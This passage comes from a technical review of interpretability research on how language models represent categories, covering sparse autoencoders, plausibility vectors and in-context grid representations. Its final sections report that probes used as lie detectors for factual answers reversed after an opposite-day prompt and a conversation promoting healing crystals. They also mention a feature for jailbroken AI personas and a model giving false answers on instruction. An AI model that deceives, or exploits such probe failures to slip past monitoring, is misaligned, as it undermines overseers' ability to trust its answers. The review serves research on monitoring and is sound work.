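The average has length √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71, and its product with a is 0.5. Its cosine with the animal sense is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.71, and its cosine with the food sense is the same. A vector taken from the sentence about pecking could equal a, in which case its cosine would be 1 with the animal sense and 0 with the food sense.

Suppose also that "robin" nearly always means the animal. Then robin has a cosine of about 1 with the animal sense and chicken has 0.71, so chicken looks like a less typical bird. People may well agree with that ranking, but the calculation reached it without any information about how birdlike chickens are. If 80% of the uses in the training text are about cooking, the average shifts towards food:

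cosine with the animal sense = 0.2 ÷ √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24.

Now chicken seems hardly a bird at all, only because people write so much about eating it.

Assuming a right angle between the two senses exaggerates the problem, since the meat and the animal have a lot in common. If the two senses have a cosine c with each other, their average has a cosine of √((1 + c) ÷ 2) with each, which is 0.89 when c is 0.6. Training also adjusts a real token embedding directly rather than averaging the senses, but the embedding still has to serve for every use of the token.

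A vector that mixes two senses still contains information about both. With hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine of 0.71 is a strong match with both senses, and a linear probe could find either one. The information is lost when k-means puts the token in a single cluster and a reader concludes that the model classifies chickens as food. In RoBERTa, "orange" was in a cluster with "chocolate" and "purple" that is half colours and half flavours.

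Taking the vector from a sentence helps only if the model has already processed the words that settle the meaning. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, but Llama and similar models process it from left to right. Both of the chicken sentences begin with "The chicken", so a left-to-right model's activations at "chicken" are identical in the two sentences. A researcher would have to take the vector from a later position or mention the farmyard before the word "chicken".

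The same difficulty affects the contextual vectors in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. When a left-to-right model reaches "chicken" in "This is a chicken.", its only clue to the sense is "a", which slightly favours the animal. Although these vectors come from hidden layers, using them is close to testing words in isolation. They could not reveal a grouping that depends on a longer text, such as a new arrangement of familiar words that a model learns from its prompt.

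### From birds to sparrows

A category is useful because it supports inferences. Someone who learns that birds have a certain hormone will expect sparrows to have it. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether four instruction-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters make such inferences. They told each model that birds are "daxable" and asked whether sparrows are daxable. The models could not have memorised the answer because the word is made up, and the question did not mention that sparrows are birds.

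The alternative explanation is similarity. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman, people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds. They may have been judging resemblance rather than using a category. To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues included members that resemble their category only weakly and outsiders that resemble it strongly. On a measure based on which object people pick as the odd one out, a bee (0.92) is closer to the birds than a penguin is (0.82). A model that relied on this resemblance alone would extend the property to bees before penguins.

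For each of 4,032 pairs, they calculated

score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)),

and counted an answer as correct if the score was above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for an outsider. The four models were right in 79% to 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They also mostly answered no, as they should, when the question switched to a different made-up property. So they were not just agreeing whenever a bird appeared in both halves of the question.

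Membership largely decided the answer, but similarity still affected how confident it was. The correlation between the score and the odd-one-out measure was between 0.59 and 0.68. On average, the models leaned towards yes for members, including the less similar ones, and only Llama-3-8B also leaned towards yes for highly similar non-members.

Rodriguez and colleagues then intervened on the model's activations, using a question about birds and orchids, which should be answered no, and one about birds and robins, which should be answered yes. They copied part of an activation from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed to yes. If that part carries the information that the second thing is a kind of the first, the model should now answer as if orchids were birds. They used a training procedure with 3,000 examples to select the part to copy.

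At the best positions, the models gave the predicted answer 80% to 90% of the time. In Mistral-7B, the effect was strongest around the last token of the second noun, at layer 10, and copying from the first noun had little effect. Because a trained procedure might force almost any result, the researchers repeated it with "chart" and "view" as the required answers instead of yes and no. The procedure was less successful every time, which suggests that the original result depended on something the models already did.

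The part they found did not track category membership alone. When they tested it only on weakly similar members and strongly similar outsiders, as defined by the odd-one-out measure, success fell from 80–85% to 63–67%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and resemblance are entangled inside the models. Some of the drop may simply come from the scoring, which compares the models' answers with perfect category reasoning. A model that often gets penguins and bees wrong without any intervention will score lower here too.

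This is much better evidence that the model uses a category than a cluster of animal words is, because changing the activation changes an inference. But it only shows the model using the category when a prompt elicits it. The researchers chose the wording that worked best, and models are not ordinarily asked yes-or-no questions about nonsense properties. The researchers also tested only concrete nouns, and they mention that they left out Barsalou's ad hoc categories.

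### Cleaning a car and cleaning a cloud

Some everyday categories apply to events rather than objects. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, and with fire is impossible. Chilling a drink with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the description makes no sense in any world. Earlier studies had cast doubt on whether language models could tell these four categories apart. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the categories inside the models.

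The earlier doubts came from the models' output. The usual test adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence and checks whether the more plausible sentence gets the higher total. But the total also depends on how common the words are and how people usually phrase things. Lepori and colleagues instead recorded the activation h at the full stop of each sentence and calculated, for example,

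v = average of (h for a probable sentence − h for its impossible partner).

For a new pair, the sentence with the larger h·v counts as the more probable.

The researchers built these vectors from one set of sentences and tested them on three others. The impossible events in the first set broke laws of physics, while one test set included biological cases, such as being born with two wings. Another contained pairs with the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, which cannot be distinguished by adding up the evidence from separate words. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on average for every pair of categories tested. In smaller models, the vectors did worse, and sentence probability better distinguished probable from inconceivable events.

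The vectors also followed people's judgements in borderline cases. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and made the same prediction from sentence probability. These figures are for Gemma-2-9B:

| Event | People who said possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
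| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes five hours from five years, but the activations do. The comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because the researchers used three of them and built them from labelled examples, while sentence probability is a single number with no training. These advantages can't fully explain the result, because sets of three random directions and sets of three directions along which the activations vary most also did worse.

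So a test of behaviour can miss a category that a probe finds, just as the cosines missed a preference for oaks that appears when someone asks for a tree. But sentence probability is only one kind of behaviour. In their comparison, Lepori and colleagues did not ask the model whether a person can clean a cloud, and it might have answered correctly. They report preliminary evidence that adding the vectors to a model's activations steers what it writes, which would mean the categories are more than a by-product.

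We should also expect sentence probability to do badly here, because it estimates how likely somebody is to write a sentence, and people often write about impossible events. In a fairy tale, for example, a model that predicts text well should assign a high probability to a frog speaking.

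## Sparse features learned from tokens and from longer passages

Lepori and colleagues chose their four categories of events in advance. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing categories, but the ones it finds depend heavily on what they train it to reconstruct. Most SAEs learn to reconstruct one token's activation at a time, and many of their features concern wording, punctuation or formatting. Several research groups have recently changed the training so that more features describe a whole passage.

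### Why rebuilding one token favours wording

The standard training target for an SAE is to minimise

error = squared distance between the activation h and its rebuilt version

at each token. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, often 20 or 128 per token, so features compete for places. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, point out that much of an activation has to encode where the token stands in the text and what comes next. Suppose that a detail of wording contributes 1 unit to the activation and the topic of the passage contributes 0.2. A feature for the detail removes 1² = 1 from the error, and a feature for the topic removes only 0.2² = 0.04. The topic is still present at the next token, but there it has to compete with another detail of wording.

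Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical argument for a related bias. They imagine an activation with two parts. One is a cue that recurs whenever a model reasons step by step, such as the word "wait". The other is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from case to case and spreads over many directions. The SAE they analyse minimises

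squared error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

If all the directions are at right angles and the dictionary contains every one of them, the best strength for each feature is its true size minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. Suppose the cue "wait" has size 1 and the rest of the reasoning also has a total size of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each of those directions then has size 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. With λ = 0.4, the SAE keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8 and sets the other 100 features to zero, so it loses the rest of the reasoning even though that was as large as the cue.

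Ma and colleagues offer this argument to motivate their experiments, not to describe how real SAEs train. The argument also depends on the reasoning having no steady direction of its own. If a model used one direction whenever it revised a plan, an SAE could retain that direction as easily as it could retain the cue.

In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues looked for "reasoning features" in the usual way, taking the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Those figures include small effects and count the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, between 23% and 66%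 of the features showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded. For each feature, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning to see whether the feature would stay inactive. The language model classed none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. The test was strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a fairly good detector of reasoning could still fail. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread across many features. Their results count against treating a single feature as the studied model's category of reasoning, but they do not show that the model lacks such a category.

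### Other training targets

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the single token as the input and changed what the training rewards. In their example, a sentence about photosynthesis is about plant biology from start to finish, whereas "plural noun" applies only to a few of its tokens. They set aside 20% of the features as high-level features, which have to rebuild as much of the activation as they can without help. The other 80% fill in what is missing. An extra term then aligns the high-level features at neighbouring tokens:

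alignment loss = −log(e^(similarity to own neighbour) ÷ sum of e^(similarity to each neighbour in the batch)).

Similarity here means cosine similarity. The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. The comparison with other texts is necessary because features that never changed would match perfectly between neighbouring tokens but carry no information.

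Bhalla and colleagues tested the features on exam questions, using small probes to predict the subject of the question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. In one variant, they aligned each token with a randomly chosen earlier token instead of its immediate neighbour. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10.

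Der and colleagues made a simpler change by averaging the activations over a whole turn (one user message or one assistant reply) and training an ordinary SAE on the average. A turn then has about 128 active features regardless of its length, while a per-token SAE gives about 128 for every token.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, applied the same idea to ordinary text, in chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. An average still contains traces of the words that went into it, so they also asked whether an SAE should predict the average of the neighbouring passage instead of reconstructing its own. The language model processes the two passages separately, so neither activation contains information from the other passage. If both passages describe the same event in different words, knowing the event helps with the prediction, but knowing the exact words mostly does not.

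| Type of SAE | Input | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token | One token's activation | Rebuild it |
| Temporal | One token's activation | Rebuild it, and keep a fifth of the features similar at neighbouring tokens |
| Turn-averaged | The average over a turn | Rebuild the average |
| Mean-Chunk | The average over a passage | Rebuild the average |
| Cross-Chunk | The average over a passage | Predict the average of the neighbouring passage |
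| Joint-Chunk | The average over a passage | Do both |

### What averaging preserves and what it loses

Suppose a category adds 0.2 to the activation along some direction at each of 100 tokens, and other influences add random noise of size 1 along the same direction. At any one token the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2, which is far too low to detect the category. Averaging over the 100 tokens leaves the signal at 0.2, but the noise partly cancels and shrinks to 1 ÷ √100 = 0.1, so the ratio rises to 2.

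A category that adds 5 at a single token has the opposite problem. Its ratio at that token is 5, but it adds only 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 to the average, which is half the remaining noise.

| Signal | Ratio at a token where it is present | Ratio in the average of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 at all 100 tokens | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 at 10 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 5 at one token | 5 | 0.5 |

In general, a signal of size a at m of n tokens has a ratio of a × m ÷ √n in the average, so averaging helps only if the category is present at more than √n tokens. This is why the running average in the ambition experiment lost a concept that appeared in only two sentences of a long story. It also suggests that averaging can work on very long texts if they keep to their subject. Der and colleagues applied their SAE to an investment document of 26,920 tokens, for which √n is about 164, or 0.6% of the text. The turn-averaged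 features included macroeconomics, which the per-token features missed. (They chose this document and one other from a pool of about 50.)

The turn-averaged and chunk-level SAEs average before selecting features, and this order also matters. A per-token SAE keeps only the strongest features at each token, so it may drop a steady signal of 0.2 at every token. Averaging the selected features afterwards cannot recover it.

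The calculation assumes that the noise at different tokens is independent. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the average is √((1 + 99 × 0.1) ÷ 100) ≈ 0.33 instead of 0.1, and the ratio for the steady signal rises only to about 0.6. Averaging can't remove anything that lasts as long as the category, such as the topic, the language or the writer's style. It can also blur a feature whose meaning changes as the context grows.

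### A wrong answer to a number puzzle

A user asked a chatbot for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. Der and colleagues ran this reply through the SAEs they had trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. The top per-token features had labels about digits, place values and arithmetic. Two of the top turn-averaged features were labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts".

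Der and colleagues found the example by browsing 316,000 held-out replies for illustrative contrasts, so it doesn't show how often such contrasts occur. The first label may also go beyond the evidence. The texts that activate the feature include other wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle, such as 99 for the highest number without a 9. If chatbots in the dataset nearly always got these puzzles wrong, a feature that responded to the puzzle regardless of the answer would have received the same label. Running the reply again with 88 in place of 95 would help show whether the feature responds to the error or only to the puzzle. The second feature is harder to explain this way because it also responds to a claim that 119 is the largest prime number below 100.

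For a more systematic comparison, Der and colleagues used 2,000 replies. To get a single list of features per reply from the per-token SAE, they either added up each feature's activations over the tokens or took the highest one. In the first test, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the feature labels and had to pick the matching reply out of ten. In the second, it compared two lists of labels and chose the one that more completely described a summary of the reply, which had 24 fields, including topic, tone, intended audience and certainty.

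| | Turn-averaged | Per-token, summed | Per-token, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right reply out of ten | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Comparisons of completeness won, on average | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% |

The 87.9% average includes easy wins against two versions of a hybrid SAE. The turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time against the highest per-token activations alone. The shorter account by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, gives 77%.

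The two tests favour different kinds of features. An unusual word is excellent evidence of which reply someone is looking at, but averaging obscures it. The summaries contain very little of the reply's wording, because Der and colleagues instructed Claude not to quote or paraphrase it. The second test therefore favours an SAE whose features describe tone and purpose. That is reasonable if the aim is to characterise replies, but neither test measures which SAE describes the model more accurately.

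### Counting high-level features

A feature can have an accurate label and still be trivial. The usual check tests how well a language model can use the label to predict which texts activate the feature, and a label such as "'The' at the start of a sentence" could get a perfect score. On Google's Gemma2-2b model, Bhalla and colleagues found that temporal SAEs and two kinds of per-token SAE all scored 0.83 on such a check.

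Wang and colleagues tried to measure directly how high-level the features were. They trained five SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations from the same billion tokens, then drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary of 65,536. For each feature, they gave a language model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) ten passages from different documents that strongly activated it, without identifying the SAE it came from. A feature counted as high-level if one coherent concept or function best explained at least six of the ten passages, and no surface rule, such as one based on fixed phrases, names, punctuation or programming syntax, was enough to explain the pattern.

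By this standard, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for the standard per-token SAE. Each sample had 1,000 features, so the sampling error is two or three percentage points. The temporal SAE scored 16.8%, no better than the standard one. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bhalla and colleagues, because the sample came from the whole dictionary and the alignment term applies to only a fifth of the features.

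The test may be somewhat unfair to per-token features. Wang and colleagues hid the activation values from the judge, so the judge presumably couldn't see which word in a passage had activated the feature and could miss a meaningful pattern confined to a few words. But about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk features also failed, so averaging doesn't make every feature meaningful.

Per-token dictionaries also contain high-level features. Der and colleagues had a chat model answer questions with instructions to be either malicious or kind, and looked for the features that differed most between the two conditions. The top per-token features included "Jailbroken AI personas providing harmful, dangerous instructional content". A researcher who already knows what to look for may do quite well with a per-token SAE.

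### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Wang and colleagues tested whether features respond to backtracking or just to words associated with it, such as "wait". They define backtracking as revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. They could separate the word from the relation because someone can abandon a plan without saying "wait", and a sign can ask visitors to wait by the entrance without anyone changing a plan. They tested four other relations in the same way, including planning and cause and effect.

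A language model wrote 500 passages for each relation. The researchers used 400 of these to choose the one feature in each SAE that best picked out the relation. They set the activation threshold so that a feature was active on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. For each of the remaining 100 passages, the language model wrote two new versions, one that kept the backtracking and the broad topic but removed the cue words, and one that kept the topic, the setting and some cue words but removed the backtracking.

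Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the standard and temporal SAEs each detected under 5%. The temporal SAE did best on the original passages, averaged over all five relations, but its features seem to have worked well only when the cue words were present.

The gap of more than 60 points exaggerates the difference between the methods, because Wang and colleagues built the test around the weaknesses of the per-token SAEs. They identified the words that activated the standard and temporal features and had the language model remove them, but they did not search for whatever the Mean-Chunk feature relied on. Ma and colleagues also used adversarial counterexamples, but aimed them at every feature they examined. Wang and colleagues defend their design by saying that someone searching for reasoning will often face texts without the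 usual cues. The result supports that practical claim, but it is weaker evidence that the Mean-Chunk feature represents backtracking itself.

The scoring method also affected the results. A per-token feature counted as active if it responded strongly at any one token, which gave it many chances to react to a stray word. When Wang and colleagues averaged the standard SAE's features over 128-token chunks before scoring them, its detection rate for the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, while its rejection rate for texts that contained only the cues rose by 24 points.

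### Topic as a rival explanation

Topic usually lasts for a whole passage, so any method that favours persistent features will favour topic. Wang and colleagues tested how well SAEs could match a passage with another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two shared very few words. The Cross-Chunk SAE ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. But the other 748 candidates came from different documents, so recognising the subject would often have been enough. Cross-Chunk had also been trained on almost exactly this task, predicting one passage of a document from another. The result is useful for building a search engine, but we can learn little from it about categories other than subject matter.

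The same problem affects the genre classifiers that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained on averaged activations. Their eight categories of web text include news reports and sports reports, which a classifier could separate by topic. The control with random weights does not rule this out, because a trained model represents topics better than a random one.

The texts with cues but no backtracking are a better control, because they change the category but keep the subject and setting of the original passage. The Mean-Chunk feature mostly stayed inactive on them, so topic alone is unlikely to explain its 66%. The feature might still respond to something narrower than backtracking, such as a story in which an obstacle appears.

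Persistent features can also reflect format. Bhalla and colleagues compared the answers that people chose and rejected in a dataset for training harmless assistants. As expected, some features, such as one for crime and malicious activities, were more active in the rejected answers. Surprisingly, so were others, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". Many of the rejected answers were long, compliant and full of quotations, while the chosen ones were often a single irrelevant sentence. The labels described the text correctly, but they didn't show that people object to formal language.

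### Language models as judges

These studies use language models to write the feature labels, and usually also to judge the results. Der and colleagues found that the judge's verdict could depend on a small technical choice. Some researchers write the first few words of the judge's answer for it, a technique called prefilling, so that the answer comes in a convenient format. In a separate check, they measured how often each version of the judge preferred turn-averaged features:

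| Judge | With prefilling | Without prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% | 62.7% |

Der and colleagues treat the 49.1% figure as a sign that prefilling made Sonnet's judgments unreliable, and they used Sonnet without prefilling for their main results. Their interpretation is plausible, but prefilling had the opposite effect on Haiku, and it is hard to say which judge to trust when there is no correct answer to compare with. The other three versions give results in the same direction but of different sizes.

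They also ran a test without a judge, using another model's vector space to measure how close the feature labels were to the fields of the summary. Turn-averaged features still came first, but only narrowly, with a similarity of 0.663 compared with 0.647 for summed per-token features. Language models wrote both the labels and the summaries, and the labelling instructions differed between the two kinds of SAE. The labeller was given whole turns for turn-averaged features and individual tokens marked with their activations for per-token features. The second format probably encourages labels about tokens.

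People could check a random sample of the labels by hand. An easier test, which Ma and colleagues used, is to write new texts with and without the labeled category and see whether the feature responds only to the texts that contain it.

### Whether the features affect the model's output

Researchers calculate a turn's average after the reply is finished, so the model has no access to it while writing. A turn-averaged feature could therefore describe the finished text well without matching anything the model used to produce it.

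Two experiments show that adding feature directions to a model's activations can influence its later processing. Bhalla and colleagues added directions while the model wrote. High-level temporal features changed the subject matter and left the text fairly coherent, while strong steering with features from existing SAEs often made the model repeat the same tokens. Der and colleagues added the direction of a turn-level feature at every token of a turn and measured the change in a feature at a later layer, but not in the words of a reply. Across 300 conversations, the changes largely matched their predictions from the model's gradients, though less closely than for per-token features. Because the researchers added the directions artificially, neither experiment shows how often the model relies on them in ordinary use.

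### Keeping both scales

An SAE trained only on averages doesn't work on individual tokens. When Der and colleagues applied the turn-averaged SAE to single tokens, its relative error was 1.80, worse than the 1.00 from outputting all zeros. They tried two designs that represent both single tokens and turn averages.

The first splits each activation into the turn's average and the token's difference from that average:

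h = average + (h − average).

It trains a separate SAE on each part. This is tidy, but the two SAEs have to share one limit on the number of active features. The token-level SAE's output also doesn't change when a researcher changes a turn-level feature, because that shifts every token in the turn by the same amount and leaves each token's difference from the average the same.

The second design, a nested SAE, uses one dictionary. All the features together have to rebuild each token, and half of them also have to rebuild the turn's average.

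| SAE | Relative error on averages | Relative error on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged only | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token only | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Two separate SAEs | 0.128 | 0.212 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested SAE was nearly as good as each specialist at the specialist's own task, and it also had features for the wrong answer in the number puzzle. But Claude judged its feature lists more complete in only 31.5% of comparisons, even for the better of two versions, possibly because half of the dictionary leaves little room for turn-level features. When Der and colleagues traced how features in earlier turns contribute to a reply in 300 conversations, the nested SAE's features accounted for more of the model's computation than those of either specialist.

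Wang and colleagues' Joint-Chunk SAE also combines two targets, but both concern whole passages, so it does not restore the detail of individual tokens. Giving more weight to the neighbouring passage made it worse at rebuilding the current one. The nested and temporal designs are more suitable for a category that may appear in one sentence or last a whole conversation, because they still produce a reading at every token.

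## Categories that form or reverse as the context grows

Reading a feature or probe at every token is useful only if the reading means the same thing throughout the text, as work with sparse autoencoders usually assumes. Several recent experiments suggest that it may not. In some, familiar words took on new relationships over the course of the text. In others, a probe that separated factual from non-factual answers at the start of a conversation had swapped the two by the end.

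### Sixteen words on a grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long sequence of words by starting at one and repeatedly moving to a random neighbour. They gave this sequence to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. To continue it correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

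They averaged each word's activations at layer 26 over the latest 50 tokens, and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they differed most. After 1,400 tokens, the plot showed a recognisable, slightly distorted grid. In another test, they arranged words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were still close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26. Other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

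To measure how well the activations matched the arrangement, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum of (distance between two words' activations)² over all pairs of neighbours.

Suppose each activation is a single number, with apple at 0, orange at 1, sand at 5 and milk at 6. If the text links apple to sand, sand to orange and orange to milk, the energy is 5² + 4² + 5² = 66. If the model moves sand to 2 and orange to 4, every linked pair is 2 apart and the energy falls to 12. The energy would be zero if all the words had the same activation, but the plots show that they differ. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict the next word.

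They also tried words that already had a strong order, arranging the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order. The two main directions still showed the days in their usual order. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, and with enough context the model followed it well. So the context had added an arrangement without removing the old one, and a researcher who plotted only the first two directions would have missed the new one. Like Barsalou's ad hoc categories, these groupings had no established name and depended on the context, though they served no purpose beyond the task.

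### Copying as a simpler explanation

The model may not need a map to continue the sequence. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, March 2026) attributes the result to a well-known copying mechanism. Each layer has several attention heads, which move different information between positions. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads use that information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what followed them. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid, so copying always produces a valid answer.

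Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024, and adding up the probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid neighbour |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
| 32 random heads of other kinds | About 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | About 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
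| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

Without the 32 induction heads, the model did much worse, but the grid was still there in the plot. This shows that the grid is not enough for good predictions. Switching off the previous-token heads did disrupt it, and Arditi proposes that these heads create the grid as a by-product, by adding some of each word's neighbours to its activation:

mixed vector = the word's own vector + the average of its neighbours' vectors.

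Suppose the 16 original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A word in the middle of the grid has four neighbours, and its mixed vector is its own vector plus a quarter of each neighbour's. For two adjacent words in the middle, the dot product of the mixed vectors is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, and each has a squared length of 1 + 4 × (¼)² = 1.25. Their cosine is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, while words in opposite corners still have a cosine of 0. When Arditi applied this one step to random vectors, a clear grid appeared in the plot.

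Arditi acknowledges that the explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads work from the beginning of the sequence.

In a small intervention, Park and colleagues had also changed the activation at the last word so that its position along the two plotted directions matched another word's, then checked whether the model predicted a neighbour of that other word. On the grid it did so 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random one. The plotted directions therefore affect the output, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the same directions help to identify the current word, and a copying circuit would also change its prediction if it received a different current word.

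Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that the model uses copying and a representation of the whole structure at the same time. They mixed stretches of a grid sequence with stretches of a ring sequence that used the same 16 words, and found both arrangements in the activations at once, along different directions. They also replaced the activation at the last word of a ring sequence with the activation at the same word in a grid sequence. In late layers, this transferred almost the whole preference for grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared in the ring sequence.

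The second result is weaker than it looks because the replacement came from a run in which the model had read the grid sequence, so by a late layer it could already contain a prediction copied from that sequence. On the first result, Kowalyshyn and colleagues say that copying would produce a single blended arrangement, but adding both sets of neighbours to each word's vector might well leave traces of both. A better match to the ring should also have lowered their normalised energy measure, but it rose slightly as the ring became visible, from 0.785 to 0.828, a change within their margin of error. Their best evidence is that adding one fixed direction, the average difference between grid and ring activations, recovered 45% of the preference for grid neighbours, while a random direction of the same length did almost nothing.

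### Using the arrangement for another task

A model with a usable map of the grid should be able to do more with it than continue the sequence. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. Their first experiment changed only where the sequence appeared. The models reliably continued with a valid neighbour when the sequence was at the start of their own reply. They often failed when it was in the user's message and they had to answer a few tokens later, although their activations matched the arrangement at least as well.

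The second experiment followed the sequence with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time for rules of one or two steps. That is poor, since a model could get about 30% on the one-step rule by picking any neighbour it had seen. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations matched the grid less well in the examples than in the sequence. They call such representations largely "inert".

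They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt described the grid. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

For most of these models, the arrangement was decodable but had little effect outside the sequence that produced it. This may be true only of arbitrary arrangements of unrelated words. Arditi mentions work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt did override a word's usual meaning and change how the model used it.

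### A direction for factual answers

Conversations are closer to ordinary use than random walks are. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for factual answers keeps working as a conversation develops. They used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a chat model.

They started with short yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, half with "yes" as the factual answer and half with "no". They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. A linear probe learned to score the factual answers higher than the others. They then placed new questions at different points in a conversation and calculated

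margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer).

Here is the calculation for two invented questions, before and after a conversation in which the model has promoted healing crystals:

| | Factual answer, before | Other answer, before | Factual answer, after | Other answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can quartz cure pneumonia? (No) | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
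| Is pneumonia an infection? (Yes) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The margin before the conversation is (2.0 + 1.0) + (1.5 + 0.5) = 5. Afterwards it is (−1.0 − 1.5) + (0.0 − 1.0) = −3.5. The negative margin means the probe now scores the wrong answers higher on balance.

The margin is a sum, so one large reversal can outweigh several questions that the probe still gets right. It also stays the same when every answer's score shifts by the same amount. If a conversation lowered all four of the original scores by 3, the margin would still be 5, but a lie detector that flagged every negative score would flag the true answers along with the false ones. Lampinen and colleagues saw some of this general lowering, as well as the reversal, in one of their conversations.

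### Opposite day

In the first test, the user said it was opposite day and told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples followed, and in one the model said the Earth was larger than the sun. The margin on new science questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction the researchers had fitted to ethics questions reversed in the same way, and so did both directions in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

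The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model should give. In the training questions that was always the factual answer, so training did not separate the two. Gemma's own answers to the general questions fell from 99.0% correct to 11.8%, as the user had asked, so the probe's result does not suggest that Gemma's beliefs about astronomy had changed.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the same kind of questions, both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factual answer as factual. A probe that only detected the expected answer would be wrong on half of these training examples. They used the second probe's more robust direction in the experiments that follow.

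### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

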